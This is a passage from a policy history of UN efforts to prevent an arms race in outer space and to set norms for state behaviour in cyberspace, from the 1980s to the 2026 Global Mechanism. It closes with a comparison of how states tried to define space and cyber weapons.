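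The committee also disagreed about strategic stability. Some delegations said that any measure should apply equally to all parties, be verifiable, and enhance stability and security. Others saw stability as a concept that served the two alliances. One delegation said peace could not depend on stability, because such concepts kept the arms race going. It also pointed out that nuclear powers had used satellites to support military action against developing countries. Satellites that reassured Washington and Moscow could therefore threaten other countries.

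The committee met every year until 1994, with much the same programme, and received at least 74 working papers. The American–Soviet space talks ended in 1991, so states could no longer argue that a second negotiation might undercut them. Meyer nevertheless found no significant change in the reluctant states' attitudes, so the bilateral talks were probably not their main reason for refusing to negotiate. By 1994 some Western delegations were saying that there was no arms race in space and no need for new law.

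The most practical work in that last year was on confidence-building measures. A Russian diplomat, Alexander Vorobiev, led consultations on launch notification, rules of the road and monitoring, and compiled draft guidelines. China and the Group of 21 feared that voluntary measures would become a substitute for the treaty, and some of their counterparts did regard such measures as sufficient. So even modest steps became part of the argument about whether to have a treaty, and after ten years of regular meetings the committee had not agreed on any of them.

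The committee lapsed after the Western Group, at the final meeting on 23 August 1994, put the recommendation to renew it in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. The group said its objection was unrelated to the issues the committee had discussed.

### The tie to fissile material

A proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons had obstructed the renewal of the space committee. The General Assembly had endorsed the idea of the treaty by consensus in 1993, and the Conference agreed on a negotiating mandate in March 1995. Hitchens reports that some members would renew the space committee only if the Conference also set up one on fissile material, and it set up neither. The Western Group's brackets of 1994 suggest that Western governments were using such linkage about five years before China became known for it.

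For the next few years another linkage was the bigger obstacle. India, Pakistan and other non-aligned members would negotiate on fissile material only alongside talks on a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association reported that, of the five recognized nuclear powers, only China did not oppose such talks. In August 1998 the Conference agreed to open the fissile material negotiation, but the committee expired when the session ended about a month later. Members needed a new agreement in 1999, and this time the dispute over space prevented it.

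China had begun to worry about American plans for a national missile defence. According to The Japan Times (2000), Chinese officials said privately, if not publicly, that such a defence would force China to build a larger arsenal, which would require more fissile material. If a country has 20 missiles that can reach its rival, and the rival builds a defence that stops three out of every four, only five would get through. To get 20 through again, the country would need 80 missiles, but the treaty would forbid it to produce the fissile material for the 60 extra warheads.

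The United States had already stopped making fissile material for weapons and held a large stock, so the treaty would have constrained it little. But talks on space could have led to limits on missile defence. China's ambassador, Li Changhe, told the Conference that many delegations considered space and nuclear disarmament no less important than fissile material. His American counterpart, Robert Grey, objected to linking the items in ways that implied they all had equal support, according to the Acronym Institute, a British group that followed the talks.

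The procedure turned this disagreement into a deadlock, because the members had to adopt all their subjects together in one yearly programme of work. China would not accept a programme that had negotiations on fissile material but none on space, and the United States would not accept one that had negotiations on space. Each could block the whole programme, so an objection to one item stopped work on all of them, including the fissile material treaty. Boese (1999) noted in *CD Remains in Stalemate; U.S. Criticized for NMD Plans* that no delegation opposed that treaty.

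Successive presidents of the Conference looked for wording that would end the deadlock on both subjects. In mid-1999 Mohamed-Salah Dembri of Algeria proposed that members negotiate on fissile material but only discuss space and nuclear disarmament, in working groups. According to the Acronym Institute (1999), many delegations supported the plan, but it was unacceptable to the United States, which did not want a multilateral forum to deal with space or nuclear disarmament. Harald Kreid of Austria, who held the presidency in early 2000, remarked that the Conference had "mastered the art of dithering, delaying, side-stepping and circumvention". Jean Lint of Belgium and Celso Amorim of Brazil also tried to find a compromise that year.

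China held back a treaty it said it supported in order to get talks on something else. But the Japan Times was too harsh in blaming China for holding up the Conference "almost single-handedly", since Dembri's plan would have given Washington the one negotiation it wanted in return for a discussion of space.

On 7 August 2003 China dropped its insistence that any programme must include the drafting of a space treaty and accepted a proposal, revised by Lint, for talks that might or might not lead to one. Russia accepted the proposal too. The United States and France did not state a position, and NTI, a Washington organization that works on nuclear security, attributed their silence mainly to their opposition to any negotiation on a PAROS treaty. The session ended in September, the fifth in a row without an agreed programme. The link to fissile material had therefore been only part of the problem,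 because the United States still objected to dealing with space in Geneva after China loosened that link.

The Conference separated the two subjects in May 2009, when it adopted a programme with negotiations on fissile material and discussions on space. Pakistan feared that a production ban would leave it permanently behind India, and it prevented the members from carrying out the programme. The discussions on space never began, although Pakistan's objection was not about space.

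### After the ABM Treaty

The dispute over space became more serious during this deadlock, when the United States left the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, along with its ban on missile defences in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty did not ban orbital interceptors without nuclear warheads, so no treaty now prevented the United States from deploying them. The ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites survived because START I also contained it.

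Until the ABM Treaty ended, American diplomats could reasonably play down the danger. In 1996 one of them told the First Committee that treaties to counter "a non-existent threat" could bring no benefit, as the United Nations (1996) reported. The treaty's end removed the main legal reason to expect weapons to stay out of orbit, although it did not put any there. On 28 June 2002, fifteen days after it ended, Russia and China submitted a joint paper to the Conference on the elements of a treaty against deploying weapons in space.

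Russia and China collected comments from other members of the Conference on Disarmament, wrote further papers on verification and definitions, and in February 2008 tabled a full draft of the Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space (PPWT). The main promises in its 14 articles were not to place weapons of any kind in orbit and not to use or threaten force against objects in space. The draft also defined a weapon in space, and states later disputed that definition. It had no verification system, which Article VI left to a possible later protocol.

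The United States sent the Conference a detailed critique that August, objecting that nobody could verify the ban and that the draft did not prohibit states from developing, testing or storing antisatellite weapons on the ground. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile in January 2007, and the PPWT would have let it keep that missile in service while barring the United States from placing interceptors in orbit.

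Washington was right to complain about the omission of ground-based weapons, but it did not offer to ban them. Silverstein and colleagues report that it thought such a ban could not be verified either. There was some evidence for this view. In the same month that Russia and China tabled the PPWT, the US Navy destroyed a failing American satellite with a missile defence interceptor, after changing only the software. An inspector who found such an interceptor on a ship could not have told whether it was meant for missiles or satellites. A treaty banning everything that could hit a satellite would also have banned much of American missile defence.

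Russia and China submitted a revised draft in 2014 that removed the definition of "outer space", which had caused trouble, but kept the same approach. An American official called it "fundamentally flawed". The European Union had been promoting an alternative, a voluntary code of conduct for space first drafted in 2008. It revised the code several times until 2014, after which the effort lost momentum. More than twenty years after the Soviet Union dissolved, the debate was still divided between supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary measures.

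### The expert group of 2018–2019

Because the Conference could not start work, the General Assembly tried small groups of experts. One group worked on transparency and confidence-building measures in 2012 and 2013 and agreed on a report. Its recommendations were voluntary, and few if any governments have put them into their national rules or operations, according to Reitmann's *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025).

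At the urging of Russia and China, the Assembly then set up a Group of Governmental Experts to consider the elements of a legally binding instrument. Experts from 25 countries met in Geneva in August 2018 and March 2019, under the Brazilian diplomat Guilherme Patriota. In January 2019 he told governments that the experts thought any future instrument should cover attacks between objects in space, from the ground on objects in space, and from space on the ground.

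The experts' list was a more balanced starting point than anything the Assembly had adopted in 1981, when Western governments asked for a treaty on antisatellite weapons and the Soviet bloc asked for one on weapons stationed in space. The list covered both, as well as jamming from the ground and the orbital interceptors that Russia and China feared most. The Pentagon was again considering such interceptors that same month in its Missile Defense Review.

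The experts found it much easier to agree on a list of subjects than on obligations. On 27 March, in the last week of the final session, India destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. The experts finished two days later without adopting a report. Under the consensus rule, a single refusal could block it, and Russia blamed the United States. Governments had no agreed text to take back to the Conference, though the Assembly has since created an open-ended working group on PAROS that is due to meet until 2028.

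### Why the majorities changed so little

The General Assembly voted for action throughout these years, usually by a very wide margin. The 1995, 1996 and 2019 figures below come from the First Committee, which votes before the full Assembly.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | A treaty banning antisatellite systems | 129 | 0 | 13 |
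| 1984 | A committee in Geneva to work towards negotiations | 150 | 0 | 1 |
| 1995 | Agreement in Geneva, and renewed American–Russian talks on space | 113 | 0 | 46 |
| 1996 | A revived committee to conclude an agreement | 98 | 0 | 40 |
| 2011 | Prevention of an arms race in space, in general terms | 176 | 0 | 2 |
| 2014 | Pledges not to be the first to place weapons in space | 126 | 4 | 46 |
| 2019 | Further practical measures, the subject of the failed expert group | 124 | 41 | 10 |

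Meyer (2013), in *The Diplomatic Context*, observed that almost every state wanted stronger rules for space, yet the same states had made no real progress towards them. Part of the explanation is procedural. Year after year the General Assembly recommended that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiate, but the Conference acts only by consensus. A government that lost by 150 votes to none in New York could still block negotiations in Geneva by withholding its consent. The United States therefore did not need to vote against the resolutions, and in 1984 and 2011 it abstained.

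The large majorities also concealed disagreement. A state could vote to prevent an arms race in space whether it wanted the PPWT, a ban on antisatellite tests or a code of conduct. States divided when sponsors proposed something more definite. In 2014 Russia won a comfortable majority for pledges of no first placement, but the members of the European Union abstained and the United States, Israel, Georgia and Ukraine voted against. In 2019, after the expert group had failed, 41 states opposed the resolution on further measures.

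Russia and China could perhaps have bypassed the Conference and assembled a majority in the General Assembly to adopt the PPWT, but the treaty would not have bound the United States, whose missile defences were their main reason for proposing it. Australia had used this route in 1996, when India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva, and the Assembly adopted that treaty and opened it for signature. But the negotiators had already finished the text, and the five recognized nuclear powers were willing to sign it. The PPWT was only a draft, and the United States, the leading space power, rejected it.

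## The United Nations cyber expert groups and their successors, 1998–2026

In September 1998 Russia asked the UN General Assembly, which had been voting on space weapons since 1981, to take up information security as well. Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov warned that the effect of "information weapons" might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's UN ambassador, forwarded the warning and a draft resolution in *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. The draft asked governments whether they should ban developing, producing or using the most dangerous of these weapons.

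The Assembly adopted a much milder text that December, without a vote. The resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (UN General Assembly, 1999), invites governments to submit their views on information security and on "international principles" that might improve it. It does not mention weapons or a ban. Russia reintroduced the resolution every year, though governments still disagreed about what an information weapon was.

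### Why Washington distrusted the proposal

American and European officials suspected that Russia would use a treaty on information security to restrict what people could read and say (Maurer 2011). The United States also led the field, so it had more to lose from limits than any other country. American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and they expected some governments to evade one by using hackers they did not employ.

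Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience* traces the 1998 initiative to Russian concern about American doctrines of information warfare and the rapid spread of the technology. Richard Clarke, who worked on the issue in the Clinton White House, later admitted that he had personally rejected the Russian proposal. By 2010 he said that Washington was blocking cyber arms control "almost single-handedly" and might need to review its position.

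The United States had raised similar objections to treaties on space weapons. Cyber diplomacy produced more than space diplomacy did, partly because governments put the treaty question aside and worked on voluntary rules. They also kept the subject in the General Assembly, away from the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament.

### From a failed report to eleven norms

Between 2004 and 2025 the Assembly set up six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) on cyber security and two open-ended working groups (OEWGs).

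| Group | Who took part | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GGE, 2004–2005 | 15 states | No report | |
| Second GGE, 2009–2010 | 15 states | Report | A call for confidence-building measures |
| Third GGE, 2012–2013 | 15 states | Report | International law applies to cyberspace |
| Fourth GGE, 2014–2015 | 20 states | Report | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth GGE, 2016–2017 | 25 states | No report | |
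| Sixth GGE, 2019–2021 | 25 states | Report | Guidance on each norm, and a reference to the law of armed conflict |
| First OEWG, 2019–2021 | Any UN member | Report | Endorsement of the norms in a group open to all states |
| Second OEWG, 2021–2025 | Any UN member | Report | A contact directory and a permanent forum |

The first group met three times under a Russian diplomat, Andrey Krutskikh. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005) gives only "the complexity of the issues involved" as the reason for the lack of a report. A member of the Russian delegation, quoted by Maurer, said the experts could not agree on whether existing law, including the law of armed conflict, was enough to govern hostile uses of the technology. The question mattered because Russia's case for a treaty depended on existing law being inadequate.

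In October 2005 the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution in the First Committee, and it continued to vote no until 2008. Russia had always sponsored the text alone, but in 2006 eight other states, including China, co-sponsored it. The 2005 resolution also provided for a second expert group in 2009, and the United States sent an expert despite having voted against the resolution.

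Relations had improved by the time that group met. In November 2009 a Russian delegation held talks on cyber security in Washington, and two weeks later the Obama administration agreed to discuss the subject at the UN. Krutskikh chaired again, and this time the experts agreed on a report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2010). It warned that states were developing cyber tools for warfare and intelligence. Since victims often could not tell who had attacked them, a misunderstanding could turn into a crisis. The experts recommended talks on norms, as well as confidence-building measures that included exchanging views on the use of cyber tools in conflict. The report included only one short paragraph on international law.

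That autumn the United States co-sponsored the Russian resolution for the first time, after Russia changed the text to win its support. Maurer's comparison shows that the 2010 version no longer asked governments to define basic terms, a request that might have been a first step towards an arms control treaty. It also replaced "international principles" with the vaguer "international concepts".

**International law applies.** The third group, chaired by Deborah Stokes of Australia, answered part of the question that the first could not resolve. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2013), international law, "in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable". If the Charter applies, its ban on the use of force covers attacks through computer networks as well as attacks with missiles. The group added that states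 must answer for unlawful acts attributable to them and must not use proxies to commit them.

The United States had wanted this finding, because a new treaty is harder to justify if existing law already applies. According to an article in Lawfare, an American journal on law and security, a special treaty could even cast doubt on whether existing law applied. Russia and China also gained from the report, which confirmed that sovereignty gives a state jurisdiction over computer infrastructure on its territory and left room for additional norms.

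The experts also took note of, but did not endorse, a draft code of conduct that Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had circulated in 2011. Under the code, states would have tried to prevent others from using technology to threaten a country's "political, economic and social security". A government could easily call foreign news or opposition websites such a threat, so the American suspicion about censorship had some basis.

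**The eleven norms.** In 2015 the fourth group agreed on a list of norms for peacetime, all of them voluntary. In shortened form, they ask states to do the following:

1. Cooperate to make the use of ICT more stable and secure.
2. Consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how difficult attribution is.
3. Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.
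4. Exchange information and help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use.
5. Respect human rights online, including privacy.
6. Not conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, contrary to their obligations under international law.
7. Protect their own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.
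9. Take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure and stop the spread of malicious tools.
10. Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies.
11. Not harm another state's authorized emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity.

The norms restrict behaviour, so nobody has to count or inspect hacking tools. They also don't cover ordinary espionage, which no major power would have agreed to give up. Much of what they require depends on qualifiers such as "knowingly". If criminals in country A use rented servers in country B to attack a hospital in country C, country B cannot breach the third norm until it learns of the attack. Country C can inform country B by asking for help, and that request also makes the eighth norm apply.

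The same report went a little further on law, but in guarded language. According to the United Nations summary, the experts noted the "inherent right of States to take measures" recognized in the Charter, avoiding the term "self-defence". They also listed four principles to be observed "where applicable": humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. These are the main principles of the law of armed conflict, but the list did not name that body of law, so experts who disagreed about it could all accept the list.

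### The collapse of 2017

The fifth group had to explain how international law applied, and the 2015 wording was not enough for that. The experts were still considering drafts on the last day of their final meeting, in June 2017, according to the official United Nations report. The report gives no reason why they failed to agree, but the American and Cuban experts, Michele Markoff and Miguel Rodríguez, publicly explained their positions, which differed on three parts of international law.

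Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence if it suffers an "armed attack". The United States wanted the report to confirm that this right applied in cyberspace. Rodríguez objected to treating the malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack, because a state could then respond to a hack with military force.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. For example, a government might disable a foreign server used to attack its banks. If it misidentifies the attacker, it commits an unlawful act against an innocent country. Rodríguez argued that the draft would legitimize punishment by any state that claimed to be a victim.

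The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what armies may do in war and forbids attacks on civilians. Cuba feared that applying it to computer networks would make them an accepted theatre of war. Markoff replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace without limits.

The American case was stronger on the law of armed conflict. Governments already used cyber operations in wars, and a rule that protects hospitals from bombs does not make bombing more acceptable. Cuba's objection to countermeasures was harder to dismiss. Identifying an attacker takes intelligence that few countries have, so a right to retaliate on one's own judgement is far more useful to the United States than to a small state. In the 1979 antisatellite talks, by contrast, the Soviet Union had wanted such a right, and the United States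 had thought it would make the agreement hollow.

Governments have not settled these questions since. Digital Watch's overview of the UN processes, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, reports that states still do not agree on whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack.

### Two groups at once

After the collapse, Russia and the United States proposed different successors. On 8 November 2018 the First Committee approved both, as FCW's *U.S., Russia jockey to shape new global cyber norms* (2018) reported. The American draft endorsed the earlier reports and called for another small expert group. Russia's draft created a working group open to every UN member. The draft also reworded some of the 2015 norms and added others, including one that accusations against states should be substantiated.

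An open group suited Russia because most states had never had a seat among the experts. The full Assembly adopted the Russian resolution by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions, and the American one by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions (Mráz and Filipová, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, 2026). Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 states must have voted for both, evidently preferring two forums to none. Mráz and Filipová note that the arrangement strained smaller delegations, which had to cover two sets of meetings on the same subject.

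Both groups succeeded. The OEWG finished first, in March 2021, with a report that reaffirmed the norms and the application of international law. Until then, only small groups of experts had negotiated such texts, though the full Assembly had endorsed them. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that the report failed to address the root causes of instability and left governments unaccountable for their actions.

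The sixth GGE agreed on its report that May, under Guilherme Patriota, the Brazilian diplomat whose space group had failed two years earlier. The experts added a page or so of guidance to most of the norms, explaining for example what a state should do when it learns of malicious activity on its territory. They also named international humanitarian law and said it applied only in armed conflict. The word "only" helped reassure governments that had feared the militarization of cyberspace.

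In October 2021, four months after Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. A commentary reposted by New Kontinent called the text "anodyne" but the joint sponsorship "a big deal", because the two countries had opposed each other's cyber proposals for decades. Neither country gave up much, because both reports were complete and the next group already had a mandate until 2025. The cooperation ended within months, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

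### The second working group, 2021–2025

Russia and its partners had obtained that mandate in late 2020, before either of the existing groups had finished. The First Committee approved it by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions. France and other governments instead wanted a permanent body, called the Programme of Action, to help states carry out the norms they had already accepted.

The group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, began with an argument about who could attend. Some states wanted to admit companies and civil society groups, while others wanted to keep the right to exclude them. The members could not adopt a programme of work at their organizational session. In the spring of 2022, after Russian troops had entered Ukraine, they finally settled the matter by accepting Gafoor's proposal that any state could still object to an organization but should do so judiciously.

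Unlike the strategic stability dialogue, the working group continued after the break between Russia and the United States. It adopted annual progress reports by consensus in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It probably survived partly because a majority of the Assembly had given it a fixed mandate, so its continuation did not depend on a decision by either government. Both governments also had a reason to stay, because the remaining members would have designed the next forum without them.

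Their rivalry continued in the Assembly. France found 74 sponsors for a resolution advancing the Programme of Action, while supporters of the OEWG backed a resolution asking states to develop all such proposals inside the group, by consensus. The Assembly adopted both, again by vote. Many delegations did not want to repeat the two-track years, and from then on the discussion moved towards a single forum.

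The members agreed on the main features of that forum in July 2024 and adopted their final report on 11 July 2025. Supporters of the Programme of Action got a permanent body with a practical emphasis, while Russia and its partners got a single forum that decides by consensus and a text that leaves open binding obligations. To reach agreement, members left out several contested items. According to Digital Watch, the report does not mention humanitarian law, and states deferred proposals for a checklist for implementing the norms and for a UN fund to help poorer countries.

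### The directory of contact points

The working group's most practical product was a global directory of officials whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) traces the idea to the third and fourth expert groups. In 2022, states agreed to create the directory, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which manages it, asked for names in January 2024. When the directory opened on 9 May, 92 states had supplied them, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024).

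Each government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one in the directory. If a server in one country is being used to attack a water company in another, technicians in the water company's country can look up their counterparts, send them the server's address and ask them to disconnect it. If the attack looks like the work of a government, a diplomat can ask the other foreign ministry for an explanation before anyone decides how to respond. Governments do not have to reply, and the directory gives the victim no way to check whether a reply is honest.

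Such lists go out of date when officials change jobs. UNIDIR (2023) studied existing regional directories and found that a few of their secretariats ran "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message. It recommended regularly asking governments for updates. The UN office planned its first global ping for June 2024. Most states had named contacts and taken part in the ping by the time Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* announced an exercise for early 2025.

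Digital Watch reports "highly mixed feedback" from states about using the directory, and members did not adopt a proposed standard form for messages. In the July 2026 debate, Vanuatu supported the directory but said that in a small administration the same few officials answer every such channel. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used".

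There is no public example of rival powers using the directory to defuse a serious incident, though governments might keep one secret. Analysts still describe making it a working crisis tool as a future task. The cyber hotline between Washington and Moscow is a separate channel.

### The Global Mechanism

The new permanent forum is called the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed its design in resolution 80/16, which refers to two annexes that the second OEWG negotiated, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The forum is a subsidiary body of the Assembly and reports to the First Committee. It does not need a new mandate every few years, so no government can end it by blocking a renewal, which is how the space committee in Geneva ended in 1994.

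The Mechanism works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, members hold a week-long plenary and a second week of meetings in two thematic groups. One group covers specific threats, and the other covers capacity building, which means helping countries with fewer resources to protect themselves. A review conference in the fifth year can change how the Mechanism operates. The thematic groups can make recommendations, but only the plenary can make decisions, and Global Partners Digital (2026) reports that all its decisions require consensus.

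The organizational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 showed how much room that rule leaves for procedural disputes. Members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair, though Russia complained that the UN secretariat had steered her nomination. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes the arguments that followed:

- **Leadership of the thematic groups.** López proposed to appoint two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Russia, Iran, China and others insisted that members approve them by consensus. The European Union and many other governments backed López, and Egypt and Senegal warned that delay would waste months.
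- **The agenda.** Iran and Russia wanted one item to follow the exact wording of a paragraph in the founding text. The EU and Canada replied that singling out one paragraph would reopen a settled bargain.
- **Outside experts.** Canada and like-minded states believed the 2025 agreement let companies and civil society take part throughout the thematic discussions. Russia regarded expert briefings as optional, and wanted states to approve each outside speaker.

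These arguments were partly about substance, because a co-facilitator can steer a group towards carrying out existing norms, which most Western states want, or towards new obligations, which Russia wants. Members left both the appointments and the agenda unresolved in March.

López had settled most of this through consultations by the first substantive session, held from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that members adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection. Australia and Egypt would lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands would lead the group on capacity building. Nicaragua and Venezuela still argued that members should have chosen the four leads formally.

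Outside experts fared worse. States blocked 50 of the 92 organizations that applied to attend, and any single state could block an applicant without giving a reason, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Private companies run many of the networks under discussion, so the exclusions may deprive delegates of information they need.

The July debate covered ransomware, undersea cables and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, among other threats. Russia again called for legally binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to the Russian information security association NAIIS. Most other governments saw no need for a new treaty. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

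EU Cyber Direct suggests that a permanent forum may make agreement harder, because a delegation can refuse a compromise and wait for next year. The working groups often reached agreement because their time was running out, and a delegation that held out risked leaving with nothing. The Conference on Disarmament is a discouraging precedent, though the Mechanism's members have at least approved an agenda for two years in advance.

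### Whether states keep the norms

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report containing the eleven norms. A Russian expert had helped to write one of them, which was against damaging critical infrastructure. The same day, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors, took over the operators' computers and opened the circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but Moscow denied involvement.

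The attack is good evidence that the norm did not restrain a state with a strong motive to ignore it, even if a court might hesitate to call the attack a "breach". The norm covers only activity that is contrary to international law, and Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict, in which an electricity grid is sometimes a lawful target. Russia could have argued on these grounds that the attack did not breach the norm. It did not make that argument, which would have required it to admit both the attack and its part in the war in eastern Ukraine.

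Shortly before the Mechanism began work, Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, concluded that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the effort to set norms. In July 2026, thirteen years after the experts said that states must not use proxies for unlawful acts, delegates were still complaining about governments that hid behind criminals and activists. Many governments have not explained what they think international law requires in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published a position. Other governments find it harder to accuse a government of inconsistency if it has never stated its position.

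Supporters of the norms reply that, like laws against theft, they can be useful without stopping every violation. Mazarr, in *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace*, sees little prospect of a comprehensive agreement but still recommends norms to limit the most destabilizing behaviour. On this view, norms are mainly useful after an attack, because they give the victim and its allies a standard that the accused state has accepted. This makes it easier to issue a joint accusation and justify a penalty.

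Albania's experience in 2022 supports this argument. In July a cyberattack forced the government to take many public services offline. After an investigation with American help, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations on 7 September. The White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, and two days later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Neither Albania nor its NATO allies treated the attack as grounds for using force.

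The norms probably did not cause this response, since the United States would have supported an ally anyway. But they provided the language for the accusation and helped present the penalties as a defence of rules that Iran, like other states, had accepted. There is far less evidence that the norms changed the attacker's behaviour, though operations that a government decided against because of a norm would leave no public trace. Iran denied responsibility. Within days of the break in relations, a second attack disrupted the computer system at Albania's borders, and Albania also blamed Iran for it.

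## Why states could not agree what a space weapon or a cyber weapon is

The eleven cyber norms of 2015 cover acts and targets, so they did not need to define which programs count as weapons. A government that wants to ban a weapon does have to define it. Russia and China tried to define space weapons in the PPWT, their draft treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and tried to do the same for information technology in a regional agreement with their partners. In 2013 a group of mostly Western states tried to define hacking software for the narrower purpose of controlling its export. All three definitions ran into problems, for different reasons.

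### The wording of the space drafts

*Definition Issues Regarding Legal Instruments* (May 2006), a working paper by Russia and China for the Conference on Disarmament, offered two definitions of a "space weapon". The first covered any weapon stationed in space, whatever its target. The second also covered any weapon aimed at objects in space, wherever it was based. A truck-mounted missile that can hit a satellite counts only under the second. Russia and China leaned towards the first, with an exemption for anything cosmonauts need for self-defence. Governments also disagreed about where space begins. Some put the boundary at 30 to 40 kilometres, above which aircraft cannot stay up, and others at 100 or 110.

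They kept to that choice in the 2008 draft, which the Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* (2008) reproduces. An object had to pass three tests to count as a weapon in outer space:

- **Location.** It had to be in space, which the draft put above about 100 kilometres. It was "placed" there if it circled the Earth at least once, followed part of an orbit before leaving it, or stayed in space permanently.
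- **Purpose.** Its purpose had to be to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on the ground or in the air, or to harm people or the parts of the biosphere they depend on.
- **Production.** Someone had to have "specially produced or converted" it for that purpose.

The location test went further than the Outer Space Treaty, because it treated even the Soviet missile that came down before completing an orbit as placed in space. The production test was weaker because, as the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* pointed out, the owner of a device with several purposes could say that it was not specially produced as a weapon.

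The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014) contains the revised text, in which Russia and China removed the 100-kilometre line and the word "specially". A weapon was now any space object "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning" of other objects, and a space object was a device "placed in outer space and designed for operating therein". Without "specially", a device with several purposes could count as a weapon if causing harm was one of them. But an inspector cannot tell what engineers intended a robotic arm to do by looking at it. The draft also does not explain what converts a satellite into a weapon. New software might be enough, as it was for the interceptor that the US Navy fired at a satellite in 2008.

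The other promise in both drafts, not to use or threaten force against objects in space, also covers weapons on the ground. The 2008 draft defined force as any hostile action against those objects, including "temporarily or permanently disrupting their normal functioning or deliberately changing their orbital parameters". The 2014 draft defined it as "any action intended to inflict damage". The newer definition is clearer, but it seems to leave out jamming a satellite for an hour or pushing it, undamaged, into a useless orbit.

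### Five systems under the 2014 draft

The table applies the 2014 wording to five systems. It leaves aside the right of self-defence, which the draft preserves.

| System | Is it a "weapon in outer space"? | May a party own and test it? | May a party use it on another party's satellite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched antisatellite missile | No, on the usual reading | Yes, even against its own satellites | No, if it intends damage |
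| Satellite that can tow another | Only if someone produced or converted it to do harm | Yes, if its purpose is repair or debris removal | Unclear, because towing may not be "damage" |
| Orbiting missile defence interceptor | Yes | It may build and store one, but not put it in orbit | No, if it intends damage |
| Ground-based jammer | No | Yes | Probably, if the interference is temporary |
| Ground-based laser | No | Yes | Probably, to dazzle a sensor; no, to burn it out |

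Su (2015), in *Space Arms Control*, a close legal reading of the draft, says that ballistic missiles arguably follow "a section of such an orbit" and escape the ban only because they are not designed to operate in space. The last stage of an antisatellite missile, however, steers itself towards its target in space. On that reading it might count as a banned weapon for the few minutes of its flight, though Su does not go that far. He concludes that the draft allows research on ground-based antisatellite weapons and probably testing too, since states usually fire at their own satellites.

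Whether the towing satellite is a weapon depends entirely on its purpose, since a spacecraft built to drag debris out of orbit could also remove a working military satellite. The jammer raises a similar problem if it is in orbit. A satellite built to jam others would fall under the ban, but *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space* (Britt, 2024) notes that any satellite with a radio antenna can transmit strongly enough to interfere with its neighbours.

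The draft clearly covers only the orbiting interceptor, and a state could still stockpile interceptors on the ground and launch them in a crisis. The United States called this a "breakout capability" in its critique of the first draft, and added that a state could test such a weapon on a flight that stopped short of orbit (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative*, 2008). According to Gandenberger's *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting* (2014), Washington repeated both objections in 2014.

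The 2014 revision also limited protection to the space objects of states that join, whereas the 2008 draft had protected space objects in general, as The Space Review observed. All five permanent members of the Security Council had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, so American satellites would have been protected from the first day. Satellites belonging to a country such as India or Japan would have had no protection under the treaty until that country joined.

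### Information weapons and cyber weapons

Governments disagreed about space weapons mainly over where a weapon had to be. In cyber diplomacy they disagreed about what it had to harm.

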